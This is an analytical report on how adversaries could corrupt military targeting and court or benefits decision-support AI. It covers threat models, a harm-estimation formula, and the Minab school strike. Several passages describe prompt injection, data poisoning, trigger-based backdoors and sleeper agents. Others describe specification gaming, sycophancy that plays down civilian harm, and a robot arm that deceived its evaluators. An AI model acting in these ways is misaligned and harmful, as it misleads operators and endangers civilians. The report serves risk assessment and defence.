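# Military and Legal AI Under Attack: How Adversaries Could Cause Mass Harm, and the Proposed Safeguards

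## What AI does in targeting and legal decisions, and who might attack it

A decision support system is software that gathers information and recommends an action, which a person then formally approves. Armed forces use these systems to find targets, rank them and plan strikes. Courts and government agencies use similar software, called legal decision systems, to help officials decide a person's rights, duties, status or liberty.

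One system may inform thousands of these decisions, so a person who corrupts it can do far more damage than one who misleads a single officer or judge. An adversary is anyone who deliberately tries to make the system cause harm, including outsiders, insiders and the people in command of it. Mass harm means that hundreds of people or more are killed, injured or detained, or lose their livelihood or legal status, through one system.

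Militaries have used computers to help make decisions for decades. The older systems follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, which makes them more adaptable. But it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output, which makes tampering harder to notice.

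### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. A decision support system passes its output to a person instead of attacking. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares how errors in the two kinds of system lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is therefore a safeguard, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken that safeguard.

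In practice, the same system can fall into either category depending on a setting. The American Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Anyone asked to permit such a system has to examine its configuration and the orders governing its use as well as the product.

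The category also determines which rules apply. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They think the omission rests on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. In their view, the software shapes the decision before a person makes it.

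### One target through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps by which a military finds, checks, approves and strikes a target, then reviews the result. Doctrines divide the cycle differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI that meaningfully supports goal-setting is probably still more an aspiration than a reality, but armed forces already use AI, or soon could, in the other three phases.

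In a hypothetical example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask an AI system to find and prioritise targets in an area. The system combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images that reveal concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and their surroundings, which militaries call a collateral damage estimate.

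Once AI has sorted the data and ranked the options, analysts will give most of their attention to those near the top. But an adversary could have shaped every source of that data. Anyone can write a social media post, commanders who suspect that someone is listening can stage a conversation, and what look like military vehicles may be inflatable decoys.

An analyst picks a target and asks the software for ways to strike it. The software pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the software raises its estimate of collateral damage. The analyst, the commander with authority to approve the strike and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added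 danger to civilians. The whole arrangement relies on this human judgement, but they must make it under time pressure, using figures that the software produced.

After a strike, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, can review damage reports and generate a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A false damage report can therefore influence which targets are struck next.

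Some target lists contain people instead of vehicles, and the evidence against them is a pattern of behaviour. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly used call and location records from Pakistan's mobile network to give each person a score, with high scores marking suspected couriers for terrorist groups. Officials probably used other information as well when choosing targets for drone strikes, but the method shows how an ordinary routine of travel and phone calls can look suspicious.

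### The three duties the lawyer applies

The military lawyer in the example applies international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians and limits the use of force. Later sections rely on three of its duties, which appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The core of these duties is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty, including the United States and Israel.

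Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Under the Protocol, they must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Most of the deceptions in this field are meant to undermine this duty by making a protected person or place look like a target.

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a genuine military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. In the worked example, the larger munition changes the forecast of civilian harm, and a false count of the people living nearby would too. Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an adversary who corrupts that information may cause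 a massacre for which nobody who approved the attack is legally to blame.

The remaining duty is to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. What counts as feasible depends on the time and information available. Software that shortens planning to minutes makes this duty harder to meet, although a commander can choose to spend the time it saves on verification.

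### One case through a labour court

Brazil's labour courts are unusually open about how they use AI. An inventory held by TRT14, a regional labour court, lists 26 projects across the system, 14 of which generate text. Their main uses include appeals, conciliation and draft rulings. Galileu, an assistant for judges, is among the best documented. TRT4 (2025), the labour court for the state of Rio Grande do Sul, cited three reasons for it when presenting it to judges and staff: the court's backlog of undecided claims, a wish for more uniform rulings, and the need to formalise the use of AI in writing them.

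Suppose a warehouse worker sues for unpaid overtime. Her lawyer files a claim with payslips and shift records, and the employer files a defence. Software extracts the details, groups the case with similar ones, summarises the documents and then produces supporting text for the ruling. TRT4 has run training for first-instance judges and their assistants in drafting judgments this way. The judge is supposed to give the instructions, decide the preliminary points and the merits, and settle the final wording.

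The court's AI governance subcommittee rated Galileu low risk in May 2026, under rules that Brazil's National Council of Justice issued in 2025. According to the minutes, TRT4's *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026), the rating is conditional on a human supervising the sorting and summarising, and on the judge supervising and finalising any draft. The subcommittee rated Chat-JT high risk because users can converse with it freely, and gave Google's Gemini and NotebookLM the same rating. It linked all three tools to tasks such as weighing evidence and applying the law to particular facts.

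That is a reasonable way to sort tools by what they do, but it leaves out who wrote the documents the software reads, which matters for an attack. In a lawsuit, the parties write most of them, and each party wants to win. The low rating also depends on supervision that does not always happen. Pedrosa (2026) reported in *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* that in September 2026 a court in the state of Santa Catarina published an order with the instructions to the AI still in the text, a mistake that careful proofreading would have caught.

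A benefits agency can follow a similar sequence. Software sorts claims, flags some as suspicious, and drafts the letter that grants or stops a payment. A caseworker then approves the letter.

### Image recognition models and language models

An image recognition model takes a picture and returns labels such as "vehicle", each with a position and a confidence score. It learns from examples that people labelled by hand. Thousands of people labelled and organised the data for the US military's early work on Maven. A language model takes text and generates more text, a fragment at a time. The same model can summarise an intelligence report, answer an officer's question or draft a judgment.

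An attacker can try to fool an image recognition model by changing what its camera or sensor picks up. They might use a decoy, which is an object or signal made to look like something it is not, or an adversarial pattern, which is a marking or signal designed to make the model misclassify what is in front of it. An attacker can try to manipulate a language model through prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that the model treats it as an instruction instead of as material to read.

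Attackers can also corrupt either kind of model before anyone uses it. Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns a wrong behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a model that performs normally in testing but directs fire at allied forces when the trigger is present. Researchers have produced similar hidden behaviours in experiments, but this does not show that anyone has planted one in a targeting system.

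The least technical method is a false input, which is information planted in what the system reads or senses so that it reaches a wrong result. An attacker can do this without any knowledge of the model, for example by inventing an eyewitness report.

### The main systems in late 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 as an image recognition effort. American drones in the Middle East were recording more video than analysts could watch, over four million hours by 2019, and the Pentagon wanted software to pick out possible targets. Palantir developed the project into today's Maven Smart System. In Klare's account of the 2026 war on Iran, Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a given target and proposes the route of attack and the munition. Anthropic's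 language model Claude was added to the system in late 2024.

Pentagon officials told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). They also credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or roughly 340 a day. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for the software in November.

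Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that one person can now plan a day of 1,000 strikes in four hours, a task that once took 50 people two weeks. His interview was covered in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). That is about 14 seconds of planning per strike. The figure is a vendor's claim about planning and doesn't show how long anyone spends approving strikes.

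Approving Maven means approving a system whose underlying models can change. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre, reports that the Pentagon had used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data and then had to move to other models. Sankar said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that application developers choose among them.

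Israel's tools are known mainly through journalists' reports. Two of them, Lavender and Gospel, reportedly nominate people and buildings as targets. A third, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.

The evidence on China comes from requests for proposals that its military has published. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined them and found that the military was seeking decision support for targeting and systems that would use public data to inform strategic choices. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they show what the military wants to try rather than what it has in service. CSET adds that the military sees these systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Officers who are given a system for that reason may find it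 hard to overrule.

### Who might attack, and what counts as an attack

The six kinds of adversary below differ mostly in what they can reach.

| Adversary | What they can reach | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy state | Whatever sensors and intercepts pick up; with more effort, networks and training data | Strikes on civilians, on friendly troops or on empty ground |
| Third party, such as another state or an armed group | Much the same material, with less suspicion attached | A war between two others |
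| Litigant or benefits claimant | The documents they file | A favourable decision, or a bad one for somebody else |
| Supplier | The model, its training data and its updates | Leverage, or sabotage on behalf of a government |
| Insider | Records, settings and logs | Money, revenge or a political result |
| The system's own commander or agency head | Everything, with full authority | Use of the system against people it should spare |

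Litigants seem the weakest of these attackers, though they have the easiest access. Most want only to win one case, and mass harm would require the same trick to work across hundreds of files. Courts have already had to deal with hidden instructions in filings, and DOL's *Decisão judicial do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026) reports that a Brazilian ruling on the subject has become a reference in the United States.

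The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after a dispute over the company's safeguards for military use. The label is not evidence that anyone tampered with a model.

These systems can cause harm through attack, accident, or misuse by their owner. In an attack, someone deliberately makes the system work against its owner's intent. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. According to preliminary accounts, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was an accident that followed a failure to update intelligence maps. In misuse by the owner, the system carries out the wrongful aims of the people in charge. This includes capture, in which control passes to people who use the system against those it was meant to serve or spare.

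Accidents and attacks differ in intent, which is rarely visible in an AI system's output. An outdated record and a falsified one can put the same wrong building on a target list. Accidents are therefore good evidence of the damage a falsified record could do, but not of how likely anyone is to plant one.

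## Estimating how much harm an attack could do

Whoever approves a system should first have a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack the system, what they would need access to, and how many people a successful attack could harm. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on AI by the stage of the system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides by Vassilev, also of NIST, divide capability into kinds of access, such as control over the training data, the model or its source code, or only the ability to query the model.

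Analysts need a separate threat model for each adversary. In *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring attacks on machine learning systems, the system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one attacker, because an employee and an outsider have access to different things. If the attacker lacks something an attack requires, that attack scores zero, however bad its consequences would be. It makes sense to establish what an attacker can access before assessing the consequences.

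### Four routes to harm

An adversary can plant a false input, corrupt the model, capture the system, or provoke two opposing sides into fighting. Planting a false input requires little access. In the threat model of *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), the adversary never accesses the AI research system they want to mislead. They corrupt a dataset and post it online, where an honest scientist's software finds it and draws the wrong conclusion from it. A false police report or a batch of invented social media posts could reach a targeting or legal system in the same way. The adversary can influence particular decisions and pass the lie off as a mistake, but they usually can't see how much weight the software gives their material or which other sources contradict it.

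Planting false inputs inside the system itself is harder. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of attacks on military object detection, considers it unlikely that an attacker could add noise to images while the system is in use, because militaries protect these systems with strict cybersecurity. An attacker can still change what is in front of the camera without access to the system.

To corrupt the model itself, an adversary has to reach its training data, its stored parameters or its updates. The training data is easier to reach than it sounds. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, points out that existing models learn largely from the internet, where anyone can publish. According to Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Russian-run websites already produce propaganda to influence AI training data. That is evidence of intent and access, but planting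 a backdoor that works on cue is much harder than shifting a chatbot's opinions. A successful backdoor would be in every copy of the model and could stay hidden through testing. But the adversary would have to guess, perhaps years ahead, how an army or agency would use the model.

Capturing a system requires either the authority to run it or a way to steal that authority. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a month-long operation that began in December 2025, in which hackers using Claude attacked several Mexican government agencies and took large amounts of data. Taiwan later announced that it had also been the target of an AI-assisted attack. In both cases intruders got into government systems and took data, but neither is an example of anyone changing the decisions those systems make. An insider or an agency head doesn't need to break in. Whoever captures a system may also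 be able to switch off the reviews and logs that would expose them.

Provocation requires no access to either side's computers. The adversary stages an event that two opposing forces will both detect, and each side's software reports the other as hostile. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI weapon on border patrol that misinterprets warning shots as an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. A third party could fire those shots and start a fight between two other forces while losing almost nothing itself. The estimate below includes only the people harmed by the first wrong decisions, not by any escalation that follows.

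### The memo's list of failure modes

A threat model should also list what can go wrong inside the system and among its users. Rosen and Anderson-Samways name eleven failure modes in their policy memo, some technical and some institutional. They state that the technical ones have appeared in experiments with frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and "could plausibly" affect military systems, but they don't claim that experiments have shown the institutional ones.

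| Failure mode | What goes wrong | What the memo rests it on |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupted training data teaches the model subtly wrong behaviour | Experiments |
| Adversarial manipulation | Misleading inputs, such as faked sensor data, produce a wrong target | Experiments |
| Sleeper agents | The model behaves normally until a trigger appears | Experiments |
| Specification gaming | Training rewards the wrong thing, such as targets that are easy to confirm | Experiments; the targeting example is conjecture |
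| Goal misgeneralisation | A goal that worked in training fails in new conditions, such as against irregular tactics | Experiments; the military example is conjecture |
| Sycophancy | The model tells operators what they want to hear, for instance by playing down civilian harm | Experiments; the military example is conjecture |
| Escalation | The model favours more aggressive options | Experiments, including simulated nuclear crises |
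| Automation bias | Operators trust outputs too much and check less | Argument only |
| Confirmation bias | Operators accept outputs that fit what they already expected | Argument only |
| Cognitive offloading | Operators hand their reasoning over to the system | Argument only |
| Deskilling | Operators lose the ability to make the assessment themselves | Conjecture |

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a robot arm that human evaluators trained to grasp objects while watching it through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. In another experiment, a game-playing agent learned to go right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it kept going right when the coin was somewhere else. Anthropic's researchers trained sleeper agents that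 passed standard safety evaluations and kept their hidden behaviour through further safety training.

None of these experiments involved a targeting system. CNAS also noted in March 2026 that the misbehaviour seen so far had been more severe in experiments than in deployed models. The technical half of the list is therefore conjectural in assuming that laboratory results would hold in a military headquarters.

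There is stronger evidence for some of the institutional failures than the memo cites. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that automation bias is well documented in academic and operational studies. They also cite research in which people who offloaded more of their thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, though this correlation can't establish which caused the other.

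The memo doesn't list capture, so anyone using it as a checklist would need to add it. The misalignment problems it lists (specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, sycophancy and escalation) can occur without an adversary, but an adversary who learns of one can exploit it. For example, if a system favours targets that are easy to confirm, an enemy will build decoys that are easy to confirm.

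### How one error becomes mass harm

Even without AI, a single false record can get a building bombed or a benefit stopped. Whether it harms hundreds of people depends on how many decisions it affects, how quickly people act on them, and how long it takes someone to notice the error.

Each person on a targeting team now handles much more work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a 20-person team at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A team a hundredth the size has fewer people who might recognise a building or remember that a map is old. Speed makes this worse, because a false damage report can affect the next round of strikes before anyone has investigated the last.

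When many users share a model or database, the same error can reach them all. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, had Maven licences. CNAS warns that if one model or model family dominates national security work, a flaw in it becomes a single point of failure. A shared database poses the same danger even when the models differ, because one false record may lead several good models to the same wrong answer.

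Some decisions, such as a military strike, are also impossible to undo. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) treats reversibility and duration as properties that change how serious a harm is. An agency can restore a payment it wrongly stopped, but back pay won't return a home that a family lost in the meantime.

The longer an attack goes undetected, the more harm it can do. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people sometimes notice a fault in an AI system only after it has caused significant harm. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm used in unfamiliar surroundings can produce confident but wrong outputs, and that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to spot such failures in real time. Legal errors can be even harder to notice, because a wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal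 until somebody appeals, whereas a bombed school may be in the news within hours.

### The estimate

Multiplying these factors together gives a rough figure for the number of people harmed, H:

H = N × T × a × s × (1 − c) × h

The table defines each term and applies the formula to two invented cases. None of the numbers in them describes a real system.

| Term | Meaning | Invented targeting case | Invented legal notices case | A safeguard that acts on it |
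|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Decisions a day | 1,000 | 2,000 | A daily cap |
| T | Days until someone detects the attack | 3 | 180 | Audits, and complaints that reach someone able to stop the system |
| a | Share of decisions the attack reaches | 0.02 | 0.01 | Less reliance on one database or model |
| s | Chance that a reached decision goes wrong | 0.5 | 0.8 | A rule that no single record can settle the result |
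| c | Share of wrong decisions that review catches | 0.5 | 0.2 | Reviewers with enough time and their own evidence |
| h | People harmed per wrong decision | 10 | 1 | Smaller munitions; a warning period before a payment stops |
| **H** | **People harmed** | **150** | **2,304** | |

In the targeting case, an enemy plants false records in a database that feeds a headquarters' target list. The records affect 20 of the 1,000 targets each day and make ten of them wrong. Reviewers catch five of these errors, but the other five lead to strikes. If each strike kills or injures ten people, the attack harms 50 people a day, or 150 before an officer discovers the records on the third day.

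In the legal case, someone feeds false income records to an agency that sends 2,000 notices a day stopping people's benefits. The records reach 20 cases a day and produce 16 wrong notices, of which review catches about three. Roughly 13 people a day therefore lose money they are owed. Hardly anyone would notice this in a large agency, but after six months the total is 2,304 people.

The first attack kills and injures people, while the second takes away their income, so the fifteenfold difference between the totals does not mean the second attack is fifteen times worse. H also assumes that the attack takes place and does not measure how likely anyone is to try.

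Shapira and colleagues use a similar calculation to rank attacks rather than count victims. They multiply an attack's feasibility by its success rate in published research and by its impact, then scale the result to a score between 0 and 10. An evaluator could take a starting value for s from their collection of published results, in which attacks on digital inputs succeeded more often than attacks in the physical world in every field. These are mostly research results, though, and a language model extracted them from the papers, with an average accuracy score of 0.8 in a check of 50 records.

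### What happens when a guess is wrong

An evaluator can usually get N from the system's logs, but a and s depend on an attack that hasn't happened yet. Doubling N, T, a or h doubles the result, so the targeting total goes from 150 to 300. Doubling s also doubles the targeting total, but in the legal case s can't rise above 1, where the total is 2,880 people. With s at its original value, the legal total would fall to 1,728 if the agency's reviewers caught 40 percent of wrong notices instead of 20 percent.

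Errors in the guesses multiply. In the targeting case, the attack harms 1,200 people if a, s and h are all twice as high as assumed, and about 19 if all three are half as high. That range is too wide to certify a system as safe, but the estimate is more useful for comparing safeguards. Finding the false income records after 30 days instead of 180 would cut the total in the legal case from 2,304 to 384. Raising the share caught by review from 20 to 60 percent would cut it only to 1,152. The memo's proposal that operators carefully review every AI-generated target would change only c.

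The terms also affect one another. If the headquarters doubles its output to 2,000 targets a day without adding reviewers, and the reviewers then catch a quarter of the errors instead of half, the total triples to 450. An adversary also faces a trade-off between reaching more cases and going undetected for longer. If the false income records affected 10 percent of cases instead of 1 percent, and the agency noticed after ten days, the attack would harm 1,280 people, fewer than the slower version would.

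Replacing the invented value of N with the pace of US strikes in Iran, about 340 targets a day, reduces the targeting total to 51. But Klare puts the death toll of the Minab school strike at more than 170, so that one accident killed more people than the whole invented attack harms. An average value for h hides cases like this. An adversary who wants a massacre will choose a crowded building, whereas ordinary mistakes hit crowded and empty ones alike. Because an adversary chooses which errors to cause, a reviewer's record of catching ordinary mistakes may also overstate how many deliberate ones they would catch.

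Building an estimate from parts can help a commander decide whether to spend money on audits or on reviewers, which an expert's single figure for total harm can't do. But the expert's figure may well be more accurate. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which applies such modelling to cyberattacks, a critic guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better. The respondent conceded that the models relied too heavily on two benchmarks.

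### Whether AI adds much to older methods

Deception is much older than AI, and a sceptic could argue that an adversary has easier ways to cause harm than attacking a model. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened before Maven existed. Officials quoted in press reports also blamed the Minab strike on human error rather than new technology. An enemy who wanted the same result might only need to falsify a map.

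Research on attacks gives the sceptic more support. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that most of the attacks researchers study depend on calculating gradients, which measure how a small change in an input would alter a model's output. Real attackers may not use this method. Boulanin thinks generative AI in weapons mostly worsens familiar risks instead of creating fundamentally new ones.

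Some sources argue that AI increases the scale of harm even when the method is old. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes Russia's use of "reflexive control", a long-standing method of shaping what opponents believe so that they make the choice Russia wants. Russia's "Pravda" network spreads disinformation on a large scale and, according to FDD, has changed how language models answer questions about foreign affairs. FDD adds that when AI agents find and summarise a false source, other systems can cite and reuse it, which reinforces the original lie. Small Wars Journal describes a hypothetical operation against AI infrastructure that disrupts hospitals, finance and military planning at once, but the scenario is not based on any comparable event.

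A fair test compares the system with whatever it would replace. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline without AI. In the targeting case, suppose an older headquarters handled 50 targets a day and every other term stayed the same. The same false records would harm seven or eight people in three days instead of 150, entirely because the headquarters handled fewer targets.

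The comparison can also favour AI. Software can check a target against more records than a tired analyst could, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to studies of how AI tools could help reduce civilian harm. They expect the net effect to depend on how well leaders implement the systems and supervise their use. If an adversary wants one particular building destroyed, volume hardly matters, and the estimates with and without AI may be about the same. Securing the model would do little to stop that attack if nobody checks that the map is accurate.

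## Checking the records behind a decision

Decision support systems base most of their recommendations on existing records. A target file may label a building a barracks, a watchlist entry may describe a traveller as a fugitive, and a court file may hold the address where notices go. If one of these details is false, a model that works as designed will still recommend the wrong action.

### How a record becomes an action

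The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the US military's database of potential targets and gives each one a "basic encyclopedia" entry, with a code that describes what the site is, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, turn the entry into coordinates for a weapon, and lawyers and commanders then review the proposed target. Any of them can question the code, but a lawyer reviewing a site recorded as a naval base will assess whether it is lawful to attack a naval base.

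A wrong watchlist entry causes harm in fewer steps. A border officer scans a passport, the system finds a match, and the officer detains the traveller. If an address is wrong, the notice goes to an empty flat, nobody replies, and the court or agency decides against a person who never knew about the case.

A false record is easiest to notice on its own, with its date and author visible. But systems such as Maven combine it with information from other sources and show the user one point on a map or one line in a ranked list. Three databases that copied the same entry can look like three independent confirmations. True information can also seem to support a false record. For example, radio traffic from a naval base would fit a file that wrongly describes the building next door as part of the base.

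Users can't easily check the raw material because there is too much of it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, warns that a tool that takes in old target codes without checking them may have "laundered" an old mistake into the strike plan, making the mistake look like a confident analytical finding.

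### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike appears to have been an accident, and there is no sign that an adversary tampered with the records, but a falsified record could have led to the same result.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, nearby watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink. None of this was secret, and the school had had an online presence for years.

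The DIA's code still described the building as a military target. An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

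The military had also been warned that its data was old, through alerts in the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams reported that three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. The reported warnings were about the age of the data and did not identify the building as a school.

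Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television report based on American coverage. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Similarly, before the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing, which was also an accident, the CIA supplied the wrong building and military planners assumed that the agency had verified it.

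The Minab strike also went ahead without a site assessment by specialists in civilian harm, according to Bloomberg, which linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) says the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for such work under the previous administration and later eliminated the positions.

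The school was in session when the first missile hit. According to Just Security, the principal moved the surviving pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and a second missile then hit that room. A third missile followed. It is still unknown whether anyone reassessed the target between the impacts, or could have.

### The death toll

Published death tolls for the Minab school strike range from 157 to 182. Most come from Iranian authorities, and an internet blackout made them hard to check. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists of the dead and matched some names with details on body bags and caskets. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) collected the early official figures. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, and a UN fact-finding mission produced later counts. The UN figure below comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says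 He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the Iranian state media figure comes from Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Origin of the figure | Killed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | 123 of them children |
| Airwars, updated 8 October | At least 157 | At least 95 wounded; includes an adjacent pharmacy |
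| Iranian authorities, in Amnesty International | 168 | At least 110 children, 26 teachers and four parents in a count of 3 March |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175 | Most of them children |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

The number 168 appears as the total in one account and as the number of children in another. Someone may have copied the figure and changed its meaning. In the 3 March count, the 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120 children, not 110. The two later counts agree on 157, and in both the great majority of the dead are children.

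### People, records or software

In March, officials and former officers mostly blamed people for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data tools caused the error, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely. They thought it was a common human mistake. Albergotti (2026) argued in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it can compare far more images and public information than an analyst can.

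Albergotti's sources said the Minab compound probably came from a target list compiled over decades, because it was a fixed site and the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they saw an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, but a reviewer who has only outdated information has no reason to ask.

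Bloomberg's September investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the military's records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted those recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

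These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. All of them begin with a false record that people failed to correct, but they disagree over whether Maven merely displayed an old target or made people more willing to strike it. An old list and a new recommendation could both have included the school, and staff may have taken the recommendation as a fresh judgement when it only repeated the list. Bloomberg's account has the advantage of coming later and from people inside the review, but they too spoke anonymously. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who said that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. That could be true of Minab without excusing the system, if nobody had programmed it to check how old its information was.

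The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this. Its lead officer, a general from outside CENTCOM, submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers. As of 23 October the Pentagon had still not published any findings. A published report would need to answer at least these questions:

- Did Maven rank or recommend the school, and did users see the age of the record?
- Who received the warnings, and who decided to proceed?
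- Did anyone request target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target?
- Did anyone look at new images before the first missile or between the missiles?

Cohen also reports that by early July, leaders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts study all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen adds that CENTCOM had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid the same mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. In July, AP (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike.

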